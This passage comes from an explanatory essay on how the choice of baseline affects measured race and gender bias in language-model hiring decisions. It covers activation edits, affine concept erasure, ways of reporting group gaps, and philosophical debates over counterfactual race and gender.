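The researchers then edited the four open-weight models. They computed race and gender directions from a separate set of short, machine-written decision prompts, and rescaled the directions to account for some numbers in an activation varying more than others. They set the activation's value along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, for every token in every layer.

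Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because zeroing, which worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B in early tests, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. That is a good reason to prefer the midpoint to zero, but it isn't evidence that the midpoint is neutral, although they call it that.

These are the interview rates with the Meta description, averaged over the four instructions:

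| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |

The race gap fell below one point in every model. The largest gender gap, in Mistral, fell from 6.8 points to 2.4. Karvonen and Marks report that every gap was below 2.5% after the edit. That holds for these averages, but with one instruction Gemma-3 12B's gender gap grew from 3.6 points to 5.4.

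The edit also worked on a cue that was not in the prompts used to find the directions. When the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group from either a historically Black or a mostly White university, Mistral favoured the Black universities by 7.6 points before the edit and the White ones by 1.0 point after it. This is an advantage over swapping or deleting words, which requires a list of every word that signals an identity.

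### Equal treatment at any level

The edit made the groups' rates equal, but at a level nobody chose. If it had only closed the race gap, both groups should have ended up between their original rates. In Gemma-3 12B, both ended up at 67%, 8 points above the original rate for Black applicants. In Mistral, both ended up at 33%, slightly below the original rate for White applicants. Someone who treated the edited models as neutral would conclude that Mistral had been favouring Black applicants and that Gemma-3 12B had been penalising both groups.

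Karvonen and Marks say that the changes in acceptance rates mainly reflect the correction of bias. This can't explain the rise in Gemma-3 12B's rates, which happened again with a description of General Motors and an instruction to be highly selective. In that test, the rates rose from 57% for White applicants and 62% for Black applicants to about 74% for both. The edit may have disturbed other parts of the computation, since the same model lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge, the largest loss of the four models. The midpoint for short, machine-written prompts may also differ from the midpoint for résumés.

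Closing the gap is good evidence that the directions carried the information that caused it. It doesn't show whether c is neutral, because any common value would have closed the gap. Suppose two CVs differ only in gender, and the difference between their activations lies entirely along v. Once both activations are set to c along v, they are identical, so the model must give both CVs the same score, whether c is 4, 0 or 400.

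A model can also treat groups equally by rejecting everyone. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had Gemma 2B decide on university admissions and told it that they did not support affirmative action. Its bias score fell from 13.54 to 0 because it stopped admitting anybody. Nguyen and Tan therefore recorded the change in the overall acceptance rate alongside the bias.

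Nguyen and Tan also edited the model's activations. Because they worked with four races, they could not use a single midpoint between two groups. Instead, they found a set of directions that encoded race and replaced each applicant's values along those directions with the average over a batch of applicants. This reduced Gemma's bias by 37–57%. Like any population average, this baseline depends on the mix of applicants.

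Auditors who only want to know how strongly a model's output depends on gender can avoid choosing a baseline c. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) set the gender direction to a series of values from masculine to feminine, recorded the model's output at each, and fitted a straight line. They point out that moving the zero point changes the line's height but not its slope. The baseline also cancels out when both groups in a fairness test share it. The cancellation is exact only if the output changes at a constant rate along the direction. Auditors also can't tell from the slope whether the model penalizes one gender or favors the other, because that depends on the output at the neutral point.

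### What equal averages guarantee

Shifting an activation is an example of an affine edit, which multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed list of numbers. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) describes what affine edits can achieve, building on a theorem from *LEACE* about linear classifiers, which multiply each number in an activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. If two groups have the same average activation, no linear classifier can tell them apart better than it could by ignoring the activation, and the reverse is also true.

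The theorem requires the two averages to be equal but doesn't specify their shared value. *LEACE* moves both groups' averages to the population average. Singh and colleagues also consider moving one group's average onto the other's, and prove that the smallest change that does this is adding the difference between the averages to every value in the group that moves. In the example, that means subtracting 4 from every man's value, so a man at 7 would move to 3. This preserves the differences among men, which setting everyone's value to c would erase.

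Singh and colleagues tested both options on short biographies labelled with 28 professions. They edited the activations, trained a classifier to predict the profession, and measured how much its success rate differed between men and women in the same profession. These are the gaps, combined over all the professions:

| Model | No edit | Both groups to the population average | Men's average to women's | Men's average and spread to women's |
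|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

The population average and the women's average gave nearly the same gaps, so the results give no reason to call either more neutral. Singh and colleagues say they moved men's representations towards women's for convenience, and preliminary tests suggested the direction made little difference. They also trained the classifier after the edit, so it could adapt to the groups' new positions. The later layers of an already trained language model can't adapt this way, so the choice of c can change the model's decisions.

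Making the groups' averages equal also left most of the gap in BERT and Llama-2. One reason is that the guarantee covers only linear classifiers. A nonlinear classifier can still use differences in how the groups are spread out, so also matching the spread helped.

Another reason is that groups can have equal averages overall but not within each profession. Suppose that, after an edit, activations have these values on some direction:

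| | Nurses | Surgeons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (75% nurses) | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Men (25% nurses) | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The overall averages match, but women are two units above men in both professions, so anyone who knows the profession can still infer the gender. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when gender and profession are associated, an edit can't equalise the averages both overall and within each profession unless it also removes all linear information about profession. They found such leftover differences in all four image models they tested on photographs of celebrities. A researcher therefore has to decide whether men and women should match overall or only when they have the same job, much as one has to decide whether an effect through work history counts as discrimination.

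He and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the edit. Karvonen and Marks's edit has no such guarantee for résumés, because they took the directions from other texts and rescaled them. Their evidence that the edit works is that the measured gaps shrank.

### Where a prompt without an identity falls

An obvious choice for c is the value along the direction when a prompt states no identity. No published study seems to have measured this value for a race or gender direction in a decision such as hiring, though some have measured something similar.

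Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, prompted eight models to identify which gender a sentence indicated. They counted a sentence as neutral if the probabilities of a female and a male answer differed by no more than 0.05, and used the average activation of these sentences as the zero point. The neutral sentences average zero by construction, so this doesn't independently measure where they fall. The rule also treats a sentence as neutral whether the model assigns "female" and "male" 45% each or assigns both almost no probability, although only the second case resembles an absence of gender.

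They then measured other texts from the same zero point in one small model, Qwen-1.8B. Masculine names fell on one side of it, feminine names on the other, and gender-neutral names generally closest to it. But a name that either a man or a woman might have is ambiguous, which is different from having no name. Most sentences with a missing pronoun fell on the female side, further than the model's choice of pronouns warranted. The edit worked properly only after the researchers moved the zero point to the average of these sentences. A neutral value from one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another, which is a concern for any edit that takes its midpoint from short prompts and applies it to résumés.

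The neutral value may also depend on the occupation. *SCALEX* (2025) compared image generators' activations for prompts such as "a doctor", "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". When the prompt didn't state a gender, the activations for chefs, construction workers and police officers were closer to those for the male version, while those for teachers were more balanced. The study measured distances between activations rather than positions on a gender direction. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) used gender directions in a Dutch version of the language model BERT and found that the model tended to default to male. Profession words often kept their stereotypical gender even when the sentence had an explicitly female subject. Dutch usage may contribute to the male default, because speakers often prefer the historically male form of a profession for everyone.

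The activation for a prompt that mentions no identity may not lie between those for the demographic groups. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) allows for this by training classifiers on activations with "no information" as a separate class alongside the groups. A direction computed from the difference between men and women can't represent that class, because the subtraction cancels whatever mentioning a man and mentioning a woman both add to the activation.

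The any-gender component in the hiring example is an effect of this kind. It lowers an applicant's score by 0.03 if the CV states any gender. A CV that states no gender doesn't turn on the "woman" component, and neither does a man's CV, so both would have the value 6 on the direction. Setting a woman's CV to 6 raises her score to 0.62, but the same CV with no gender stated scores 0.65. The edit can't close the remaining gap of 0.03 because the any-gender component isn't on the direction.

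## Reporting how far the result depends on the baseline

Researchers can't measure an identity effect without a baseline, but they can show which of their findings would change with a different one. In the invented hiring example, the woman's CV scores 0.04 below the man's whichever of the four baselines they share, but which gender moves the score more depends on the baseline. "Woman" moves the score by 0.07 and "man" by 0.03 when measured from the prompt that states no gender, and these figures are reversed when measured from the placeholder "abc".

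### Distances, ratios and interactions

The two figures swap because an absolute distance ignores direction. The woman's score is further from the baseline when the baseline is above 0.60, the midpoint between the man's and woman's scores, and the man's is further when it is below. "The model reacts more strongly to women" therefore means only that the baseline scored above 0.60. Averaging signed shifts over many prompts solves this problem because the baseline cancels out of the gap, whereas averaging absolute shifts, as Schäfer and colleagues did, does not.

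Ratios and percentages can also change with the baseline:

| Baseline | Effect of "woman" divided by effect of "man" | Woman's change | Man's change | Gap between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gender stated (0.65) | 2.3 | −10.8% | −4.6% | 6.2 points |
| The man (0.62) | Undefined | −6.5% | 0% | 6.5 points |
| Average of the two (0.60) | −1 | −3.3% | +3.3% | 6.7 points |
| "abc" (0.55) | 0.4 | +5.5% | +12.7% | 7.3 points |

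Dividing one score by the other is safe. The woman's score is 0.58/0.62, or 93.5%, of the man's, and no baseline enters the calculation.

An interaction is a difference between two effects, such as the effect of "woman" on applications for two kinds of job. Suppose the scores so far were for an engineering job, and the model also scores applicants for a nursing job:

| | Engineering | Nursing |
|---|---|---|
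| No gender stated | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Man | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Woman | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Effect of "woman" compared with no gender | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Effect of "woman" compared with "man" | −0.04 | −0.02 |

"Woman" lowers the score more in nursing than in engineering when compared with no gender, but more in engineering when compared with "man". The baseline doesn't cancel out when the two jobs are compared because its score differs between them.

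Political scientists have the same problem with conjoint experiments, in which people judge profiles (of election candidates, for example) whose features vary at random. Researchers often estimate each feature's effect relative to a reference category and then compare the effects between groups of respondents. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, use published articles to show that these differences can have arbitrary sign, size and statistical significance. They recommend reporting marginal means (the average ratings of all profiles with a given feature), along with one overall test for differences between the groups. In the jobs example, the equivalent is to print the top three rows, so readers can see that women, like everyone else, score higher in nursing than in engineering.

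When features interact, the baseline can also change how credit for a single prediction is divided among them. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If both features are 0 in the baseline, each gets half the credit. If only the second is 0 and the first stays at 1, the second gets all the credit. The total is 1 in both cases. If the first feature were gender, the second baseline would make it look irrelevant, even though setting it to 0 would make the output 0.

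### Scores, gaps and averages

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to publish each group's average score. Johfre and Freese give an example from a US survey in which people rated their own social position from 1 to 10. A conventional table shows +0.313 for "married (vs. not married)", falling to +0.033 after adjusting for income. Their alternative table has the averages for married and unmarried people, 6.404 and 6.091 before the adjustment and 6.270 and 6.237 after it, with the difference underneath. Neither group has to be the reference, and readers can see where both groups are on the scale.

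A table of scores for every group, the no-identity prompt and the placebos would let readers subtract whichever baseline suits their question. They would also need the standard error of each important gap. In an identity swap, a strong CV raises both the man's score and the woman's, so the gap between them is usually more precise than readers would estimate from the two separate standard errors.

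Another option is to report every pairwise gap. *Inequality and Total Effect Summary Measures for Nominal and Ordinal Variables* (Mize and Han, 2025) does this for US hourly wages, adjusted for age and gender. The predicted averages were $23.48 for White adults, $20.04 for Black adults, $19.71 for Hispanic adults and $30.14 for all other adults. With White adults as the reference, a table would list only three gaps. The full set of six also shows that Black and Hispanic adults earned about the same, and that all other adults earned over $10 more than either group.

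The number of gaps grows quickly, since L groups make L(L − 1)/2 pairs. Mize and Han point out that 16 groups make 120 pairs, and that testing all of them at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 99.8% of the time. That figure assumes the tests are independent, but they all use the same 16 averages. Accounting for this overlap lowers the chance to about 85% for groups of equal size.

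Researchers can shorten the list by testing only the gaps they had a reason to expect. Mize and Han also propose averaging the sizes of all the gaps, which gives $5.79 for the wage data. This average doesn't depend on the baseline, which cancels within each gap before the sign is dropped. But it doesn't show which groups earn more, and random error tends to inflate it because a gap's size can't be negative.

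Reporting deviations from an average takes only one number per group, but the researcher has to decide how to weight the groups. Suppose non-binary applicants score 0.48 in the hiring example, and 50% of applicants are men, 40% are women and 10% are non-binary.

| Group | Score | Compared with the equally weighted average (0.56) | Compared with the population average (0.59) | Compared with everyone else |
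|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Women | 0.58 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.017 |
| Non-binary people | 0.48 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.122 |

The figure for women is above the average when groups are weighted equally and below it when they are weighted by population. It is 0.04 below the figure for men under both weightings, so the choice of weights doesn't change the gaps between groups.

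Equal weights suit an experiment in which every CV appears in every version, while population weights suit a question about the actual applicants. But an equally weighted average depends on how the researcher divides people into categories. Splitting men into two categories that both score 0.62 would raise the average to 0.575 and cut women's lead over it from 0.02 to 0.005.

Population weights make large groups look closer to normal, because they contribute more to the average. Freese and Johfre (2022) show this in *Binary contrasts for unordered polytomous regressors*, using data on how Americans rate their social position. Latino respondents were 0.33 points below the overall average, about four times as far from it as White respondents, who were 0.08 above. But White people made up about two-thirds of the sample, so they were compared with an average that came mostly from their own ratings.

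Freese and Johfre prefer to compare each group with everyone outside it. Latino respondents were 0.38 below everyone else and White respondents 0.25 above, so the ratio falls to 1.5. If p is the group's share of the sample, the two measures are related by

difference from the average = (1 − p) × difference from everyone else.

The disadvantage is that "everyone else" is a different set of people for each group, so readers can't find the gap between two groups by subtracting one figure from the other. In the last column of the hiring table, men's figure is 0.077 above women's, but their scores differ by 0.04. Readers have to multiply each figure by 1 − p before subtracting.

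Researchers can also report a range over several baselines. The effect of "woman" runs from −0.07 to +0.03 over the four original baselines, so its sign depends on which one is chosen. But one odd baseline can set the end of a range. Without the garbled-looking "abc", the range is −0.07 to −0.02 and the sign no longer changes. Readers need to know which baseline produced each end. The range is also not a confidence interval, since testing more CVs wouldn't make it narrower.

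Averaging over the four baselines gives −0.025 for "woman" and +0.015 for "man", the same results as a single baseline that scored their average, 0.605. Averaging therefore amounts to using a fifth baseline, and researchers can't use it to answer any of the questions they chose the original four for. Averaging makes more sense for interchangeable baselines, such as a set of placebo lines, as long as researchers also report the spread.

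### Rules for choosing a reference category

For tables that do need a reference category, Johfre and Freese offer five rules. Researchers should use the first that applies:

1. If theory makes one group the natural starting point, as with the control group in an experiment, use it.
2. If the other categories all develop from one category, use that one. "Divorced" and "widowed" both follow from "married", for example.
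3. If the categories measure a quantity, use the lowest, such as the youngest age group.
4. If one category is the negation of the other, use the negation, such as "not married".
5. Otherwise, use the group with the lowest predicted outcome, so that the numbers in the table are positive.

A prompt with no stated gender resembles a control group, and so satisfies rule 1, only if the model doesn't assume a gender. To compare men with women, researchers would use rule 5. The reference would be women in the hiring example, where the row would read "man (vs. woman): +0.04", and men in the audit of 29 models, where the instruction-tuned models favoured women.

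Rule 5 stops one gender from always being the default, and the positive numbers it produces are easier to read. But the reference can change from one study to the next, so readers have to check it each time. The rule also presents every gap as an advantage for the higher-scoring group, which may lead readers to look for the cause in that group. With only two or three groups, printing each group's score avoids both problems.

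Johfre and Freese give two further arguments against always using the dominant group as the baseline. First, they cite an experiment in which reading that "girls are as good as boys at math" increased gender stereotyping, apparently because the sentence makes boys the standard. The experiment tested a sentence, so it is only indirect evidence about tables. Second, when White men are the baseline and the model allows the effect of gender to vary by race, readers of the table can see the result for White men at once but need the most arithmetic to find the result for women of colour. They usually can't calculate the standard error of that result.

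### Is it enough to state the baseline?

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that divide credit for a prediction among features. It asks researchers to report:

- the model and the output they are explaining, the definition of each feature, and the baseline;
- how they fill in missing features, their path or sampling method, the mathematical properties it guarantees, and the approximation error;
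- checks that the explanation depends on the model, tests of its accuracy or stability, and known ways it could fail.

They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. They also argue that dependence on a baseline is correct behaviour, and is a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present a result that depends on it as canonical.

This is right about the dependence, because a method should give different answers to different questions. But a researcher can meet both conditions and still mislead readers.

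A lender could openly report that it compares every rejected applicant with someone of the same gender, without claiming that this is the canonical baseline, but its explanations would still be useless for detecting gender discrimination. More generally, someone who chooses the comparison data can shrink a reported effect.

A stated baseline can also have a misleading name. "No gender stated" accurately describes a prompt, but if the model treats the applicant as a man, the comparison is effectively with men.

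A report may also describe the baseline too vaguely. In one of Sarpong and Commey's sample reports, about a credit-risk model, the baseline is 1,000 records from the training data. For an identity attribute, readers also need to know how many of those records belong to each group, since a mostly male baseline made the removals company's sexist model look only mildly sexist.

Researchers must therefore state the baseline and make sure their conclusion fits it. If they tried several baselines, they should report them all. Sarpong and Commey partly allow for this, since one aim of their checklist is to let readers judge whether an explanation suits their question.

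### How grouping race and age changes the result

The checklist also asks how researchers defined each feature, because results for differently grouped features aren't directly comparable. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured how much these definitions matter. They trained models on US census data from Virginia and calculated Shapley values with SHAP. One set of data covered 46,144 people, and the model had to classify their incomes as above or below $50,000.

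In one person's explanation, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. The researchers then divided age into 12 equal-width bands and replaced each person's exact age with their band's median. The weight fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place, although the model hadn't changed. They suggest that an exact age can be unusual in the data while the band containing it is common. An unusual value differs more from the background sample, so it can get more credit.

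For the wider results, the researchers trained a new model for each way of grouping the data. Age moved by up to 20 places in some people's rankings, and where it had been the most important feature, it often fell three to five places. When the researchers reduced race to two categories, one group and everyone else, its average importance fell whichever group they singled out. The fall was small when that group was White people and large when it was Asian people. Because each grouping had its own model, these changes don't show how far the explanation of a fixed model would move. A model that receives only the merged category can't directly use differences between the groups within it, so a low importance for race may describe that model accurately.

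Merging can also hide differences that do affect people. In the three-group hiring example, women score 0.04 below men and 0.10 above non-binary people. If 50% of the applicants were men, 30% women and 20% non-binary, the average for everyone who isn't a woman would be

(0.5 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.48) / 0.7 = 0.58,

which is exactly the women's score. A study that compared "women" with "not women" would find no effect of gender.

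Software often stores race as one yes-or-no column per category, and SHAP credits each column separately. For a White applicant, SHAP may assign credit both to being White and to not being Black, so someone who reads only one column could miss much of the total effect of race. Hwang and colleagues calculate that total by adding up the credits for all the race columns.

### Questions to ask about a study

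1. Have the researchers named the baseline? If it is a person, look for that person's other attributes. If it is an average, look for each group's share.
2. Does the baseline match the conclusion? A gap between two groups doesn't support a claim that one of them pays a penalty.
3. Is the main result a signed gap between groups? If it is an absolute distance or a ratio of effects, try recalculating it with another baseline.
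4. If the study compares effects across jobs, models or groups of people, does the baseline have the same score in each? If it doesn't, compare the scores directly.
5. If the researchers call the baseline neutral, did they test it with other wordings and with placebos?
6. Could a merged category contain groups that the model treats in opposite ways?
7. Have the researchers reported every baseline they tried, with the uncertainty of each result?

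## Whether any baseline for a social attribute can be justified

Reporting several baselines doesn't settle whether one of them is right. There are serious arguments for four: the treatment of the advantaged group, the population average, ignorance of the attribute, and equality between groups. We can't choose among them by mathematics alone, since even the uniqueness theorem for Shapley values applies only once a baseline has been chosen. The case for each depends partly on what counts as treating people fairly.

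### The advantaged group and the population average

The best reason to use the advantaged group as the baseline is that its treatment shows what everyone else is missing. If a company interviews men but turns away women with the same CV, the natural remedy is to interview the women too. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a similar comparison as the leading model of discrimination in law and social science, though she rejects it. In that model, discrimination occurs when a Black person suffers an outcome that an otherwise identical white person would have escaped.

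The main objection is that this baseline makes one group's treatment the norm, and that treatment may be a bad norm. In the Maastricht exams, graders favoured students of their own nationality, so treating everyone like those students would have spread the favouritism instead of removing it. An auditor also has to know in advance which group is favoured. All 20 instruction-tuned models in the hiring audit favoured women, though many people would have guessed men.

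The population average avoids singling out a group, and it has a clear meaning when places are limited. Suppose the scores in the invented hiring example are interview rates, and 100 men and 100 women with equally good CVs apply. The company interviews 62 men and 58 women. If it ignored gender but still held 120 interviews, it would interview about 60 of each. The average is therefore the rate both groups would get if the company treated them equally without adding interviews.

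That rate still depends on the mix of men and women. The researcher also has to choose the population, which could be the applicants for this job, applicants across the industry or the national workforce. And the average includes any existing unfair treatment. At the removals company that recommended every man and no women, the average was 0.9, which nobody would call a fair score for a woman or a man.

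### Ignorance and equality

Ignorance is an attractive baseline because institutions can create it, as universities do when they mark exams anonymously. It can also arise without an experiment. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses a 2006 study in which Grogger and Ridgeway compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night. They assumed that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark before stopping the car. On that assumption, the disparity at night shows what to expect if officers don't discriminate in choosing whom to stop.

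Suppose Black drivers make up 30% of daytime stops and 24% of night-time stops. By the study's reasoning, the extra six percentage points come from officers being able to see the drivers' race. The researcher doesn't need to know what share of drivers are Black, as long as that share and the way people drive are the same by day and by night. But the comparison misses any discrimination that doesn't depend on seeing the driver. For example, if police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily at all hours, both percentages rise.

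The larger problem is that people who don't know someone's race or gender may guess. An officer may guess from the car or the street, and the tests of default personas found signs that language models also infer unstated attributes. An attribute may therefore still affect a decision when the decision-maker hasn't been told it.

Counterfactual fairness doesn't need a neutral baseline because it requires equality between groups. For example, the requirement that a man and a woman with the same CV get the same score treats both genders alike, and an auditor can check it without finding a neutral applicant.

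Equality is weak as a baseline because it has no zero point. Any shared score satisfies it. Gemma 2B, for example, satisfied it by rejecting every university applicant. Equality can therefore show that a model treats women and men differently, but not whether it penalises women or favours men.

### Why a healthy patient makes a better baseline

In medicine, a baseline of the same patient without the disease seems to avoid these problems. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) used this baseline in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* to explain how classifiers detect disease in medical images. One of their datasets consists of pressure recordings from the oesophagus. In some disorders, the normal pattern of pressure is absent. An all-zeros baseline also shows no pressure, so integrated gradients gives little or no credit to the region that reveals the disorder.

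Geiger and colleagues propose that a baseline should meet three conditions:

- The classifier finds no evidence of the disease in it.
- It is a plausible medical image.
- It is close to the patient's own image.

They trained generative models to produce such images, then measured how much of the credit fell outside the diseased area. Lower figures are better:

| Baseline | Oesophagus recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
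|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred version of the image | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Sample of training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Average of healthy patients | 81% | 91% | 83% |
| Healthy version of the same patient | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The last row uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the patient's image and then removes it while steering towards a healthy result. A second kind of generative model gave similar figures. Most of the credit fell outside the diseased area even with the best baseline. Using this measure also means assuming that a good explanation should point to that area, but the classifier may use information from elsewhere, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge.

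The healthy version of the same patient worked much better as a baseline than the average of healthy patients. An average brain differs from the patient's in anatomy as well as in lacking the disease, so the explanation attributes part of the effect to irrelevant differences.

In the hiring example, the CV with no stated gender comes closest to meeting the three conditions. It is plausible and nearly identical to the woman's CV, but the rest of the text may still suggest a gender, or the model may assume one. The man's CV is just as plausible and as close to the woman's, but it states a gender. "abc" isn't a plausible CV.

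In medicine, researchers can compare a generated healthy image with images of real healthy patients, as Geiger and colleagues did. Nobody can do the same for a genderless applicant, because no real applicant falls outside every gender category.

"Healthy" also includes a judgement about what ought to be there. A doctor looks for what is wrong with the patient, and a healthy version shows the patient with the fault removed. In the hiring example, any fault is in the model's scoring, not in the applicant being a woman, so the counterpart of a healthy patient is a fair model. Defining a fair model leads back to equality between groups, which doesn't determine what score the model should give.

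### The objection that there is nothing to take away

Some critics argue that the search for a baseline rests on a mistake about what race and gender are. Kohler-Hausmann's version concerns race and can be set out in five steps:

1. Measuring the effect of race on a decision means comparing a person with the same person after changing only their race.
2. Race isn't a bodily trait like freckles. It is a position in a system of social relations that slavery, segregation and other practices created, and skin colour is a sign of that position.
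3. Those relations shape a person's schooling, home and work, and also how other people interpret them. They are part of what race is.
4. Changing someone's race and nothing else is therefore impossible. Changing only the sign leaves most of what race is untouched, and changing the rest produces a different person.
5. So no comparison can isolate the effect of race alone.

The argument applies equally to removing race. Kohler-Hausmann denies that decision-makers first see a "neutral" person with certain credentials and then add a race. If she is right, there is no raceless applicant to use as the baseline.

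The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend with the example of Catholicism. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and each exists without the other. The authority of the Pope and Sunday Mass, however, are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, it would make little sense to assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is similarly part of the social meaning of sex, so a causal diagram that treats sex and choice of department as separate parts misdescribes both.

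Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a researcher who tries to make a Black and a white applicant equal in education by giving each a high-school diploma. Because of segregation and neglect, employers may assume that the Black applicant's school was worse. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from a mostly white school, but then the Black applicant would be unusual. A diploma from an integrated school is no more neutral in a city with few such schools.

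Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by elimination. Counterfactual fairness requires that races exist and that a person's race can be varied in isolation. Racial sceptics deny that races exist, and social constructivists see race as a product of history and power that can't be varied this way. That leaves treating race as a biological attribute, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

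Kasirzadeh and Smart add a second problem, which arises even if such a change makes sense. A common way to judge a counterfactual is to imagine the world most similar to ours in which the change has occurred, but similarity is vague. For example, it sounds true that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which the button failed would be far more similar to ours than one in which the war took place. When we imagine a person as being of a different race, someone has to decide which similarities matter, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that people in different social positions may decide differently.

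Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede that one can easily tell a decision-maker that a particular candidate is Catholic but rejects the Pope's authority, and then record the decision. One can likewise swap the identity in a language model's prompt. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the conclusion that the candidate comparison isolates the effect of Catholicism.

### Changing a perception or a signal

The most widely accepted reply, which James Greiner and Donald Rubin set out in 2011, is to study the decision-maker instead of the applicant. As Kohler-Hausmann describes it, the experiment changes the race that the decision-maker perceives, while the applicant remains the same person with the same history before the decision.

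Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond that perceiving a person's race changes how people perceive everything else. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an onlooker sees a woman murmur and wave a stick. If she has warts and a pointed hat, the onlooker sees a witch casting a spell with a wand. If she has neither, the onlooker sees a woman talking to herself and moving a branch. The movements are identical, but the onlooker sees a different action, not just a different person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite evidence that race works similarly. In one experiment, people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if a Black person did it.

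The choice of baseline affects what a finding of equal treatment means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a study in which prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their arrest charges and numbers of previous arrests were similar. The study concluded that perceived race had little effect. But the same number of arrests can be evidence of different conduct if the police arrest one group more readily.

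An invented example shows how large the difference can be. In each of two groups, 20% of people have committed an offence. Police arrest 30% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other, which they patrol more heavily, and they never arrest an innocent person. The share of offenders among people with no arrests is then

lightly policed group: (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 15%

heavily policed group: (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9%.

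A model that gives everyone with no arrests the same risk score passes an identity-swap test, although a clean record is better evidence of innocence in a more heavily policed group. Whether the model should use that information is a moral question. Someone who thinks it should will not see lower scores for members of that group with no arrests as discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that treating people with equal records equally isn't race-neutral, because it depends on a judgment about which similarities between people count.

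Greiner and Rubin's reply works better when the decision-maker is a language model than when it is a prosecutor. The researcher controls every word of the prompt and can run the same model on both versions, with neither run affecting the other. The difference f(woman) − f(man) is therefore defined whatever gender is. It includes any change in how the model interprets the rest of the CV, but that change is part of the model's response to the swap and no reason to discard the result. The difference measures the effect of changing a word in a particular text, not the effect of gender on a person's life or of gender apart from its associations. The reply also doesn't provide a neutral baseline, because both versions state a gender.

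Weinberger objects to Greiner and Rubin's proposal for another reason. An experiment with names on CVs can reveal discrimination even if nobody knows who read each CV or when they noticed the applicant's race. He therefore describes the name as a signal of the applicant's category. The researcher changes the signal from its normal value for one category to its normal value for another, without changing the category itself, and observes the decision.

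He compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer can describe an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test works even though the value of authenticity is a social convention.

Kohler-Hausmann invents a society in which commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. She argues that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the point, because people give way to royalty, not to a cape. Weinberger agrees that lending a commoner a cape wouldn't explain why Royals have privileges, but points out that it would still be a good test of whether people on the pavement treat Royals differently.

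The test works only if the signal is reliable. In an experiment with CVs, Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from birth records and surveyed people about them. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American but not recognised as such by respondents. An auditor of a language model needs an equivalent check on what the model associates with the names.

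Weinberger also accepts that some signals can't be isolated. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a version in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, using the same words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some asked why he smiled so much. This may not show that Clinton was unharmed by being a woman, because people judge a man's smile differently from a woman's. A better test might have changed the smiling too, and then perhaps the tone of voice and the gestures. If there is no end to the changes needed, the test no longer compares two versions of the same politician.

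A short prompt with one stated gender is at the easy end of this range. A long CV or a conversation is harder, because the researcher has to decide whether a women's football team, a career break or a style of writing should change with the gender. Weinberger concludes that the answer depends on the question and on a moral judgement about what a decision-maker may take into account. For example, researchers hold qualifications fixed in a hiring test because an employer who relies on them isn't thereby discriminating, even if they also help indicate race.

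### Race as a bundle

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks" that includes names, neighbourhoods and dialects. An experiment can change one of these elements, although nobody can change the whole bundle.

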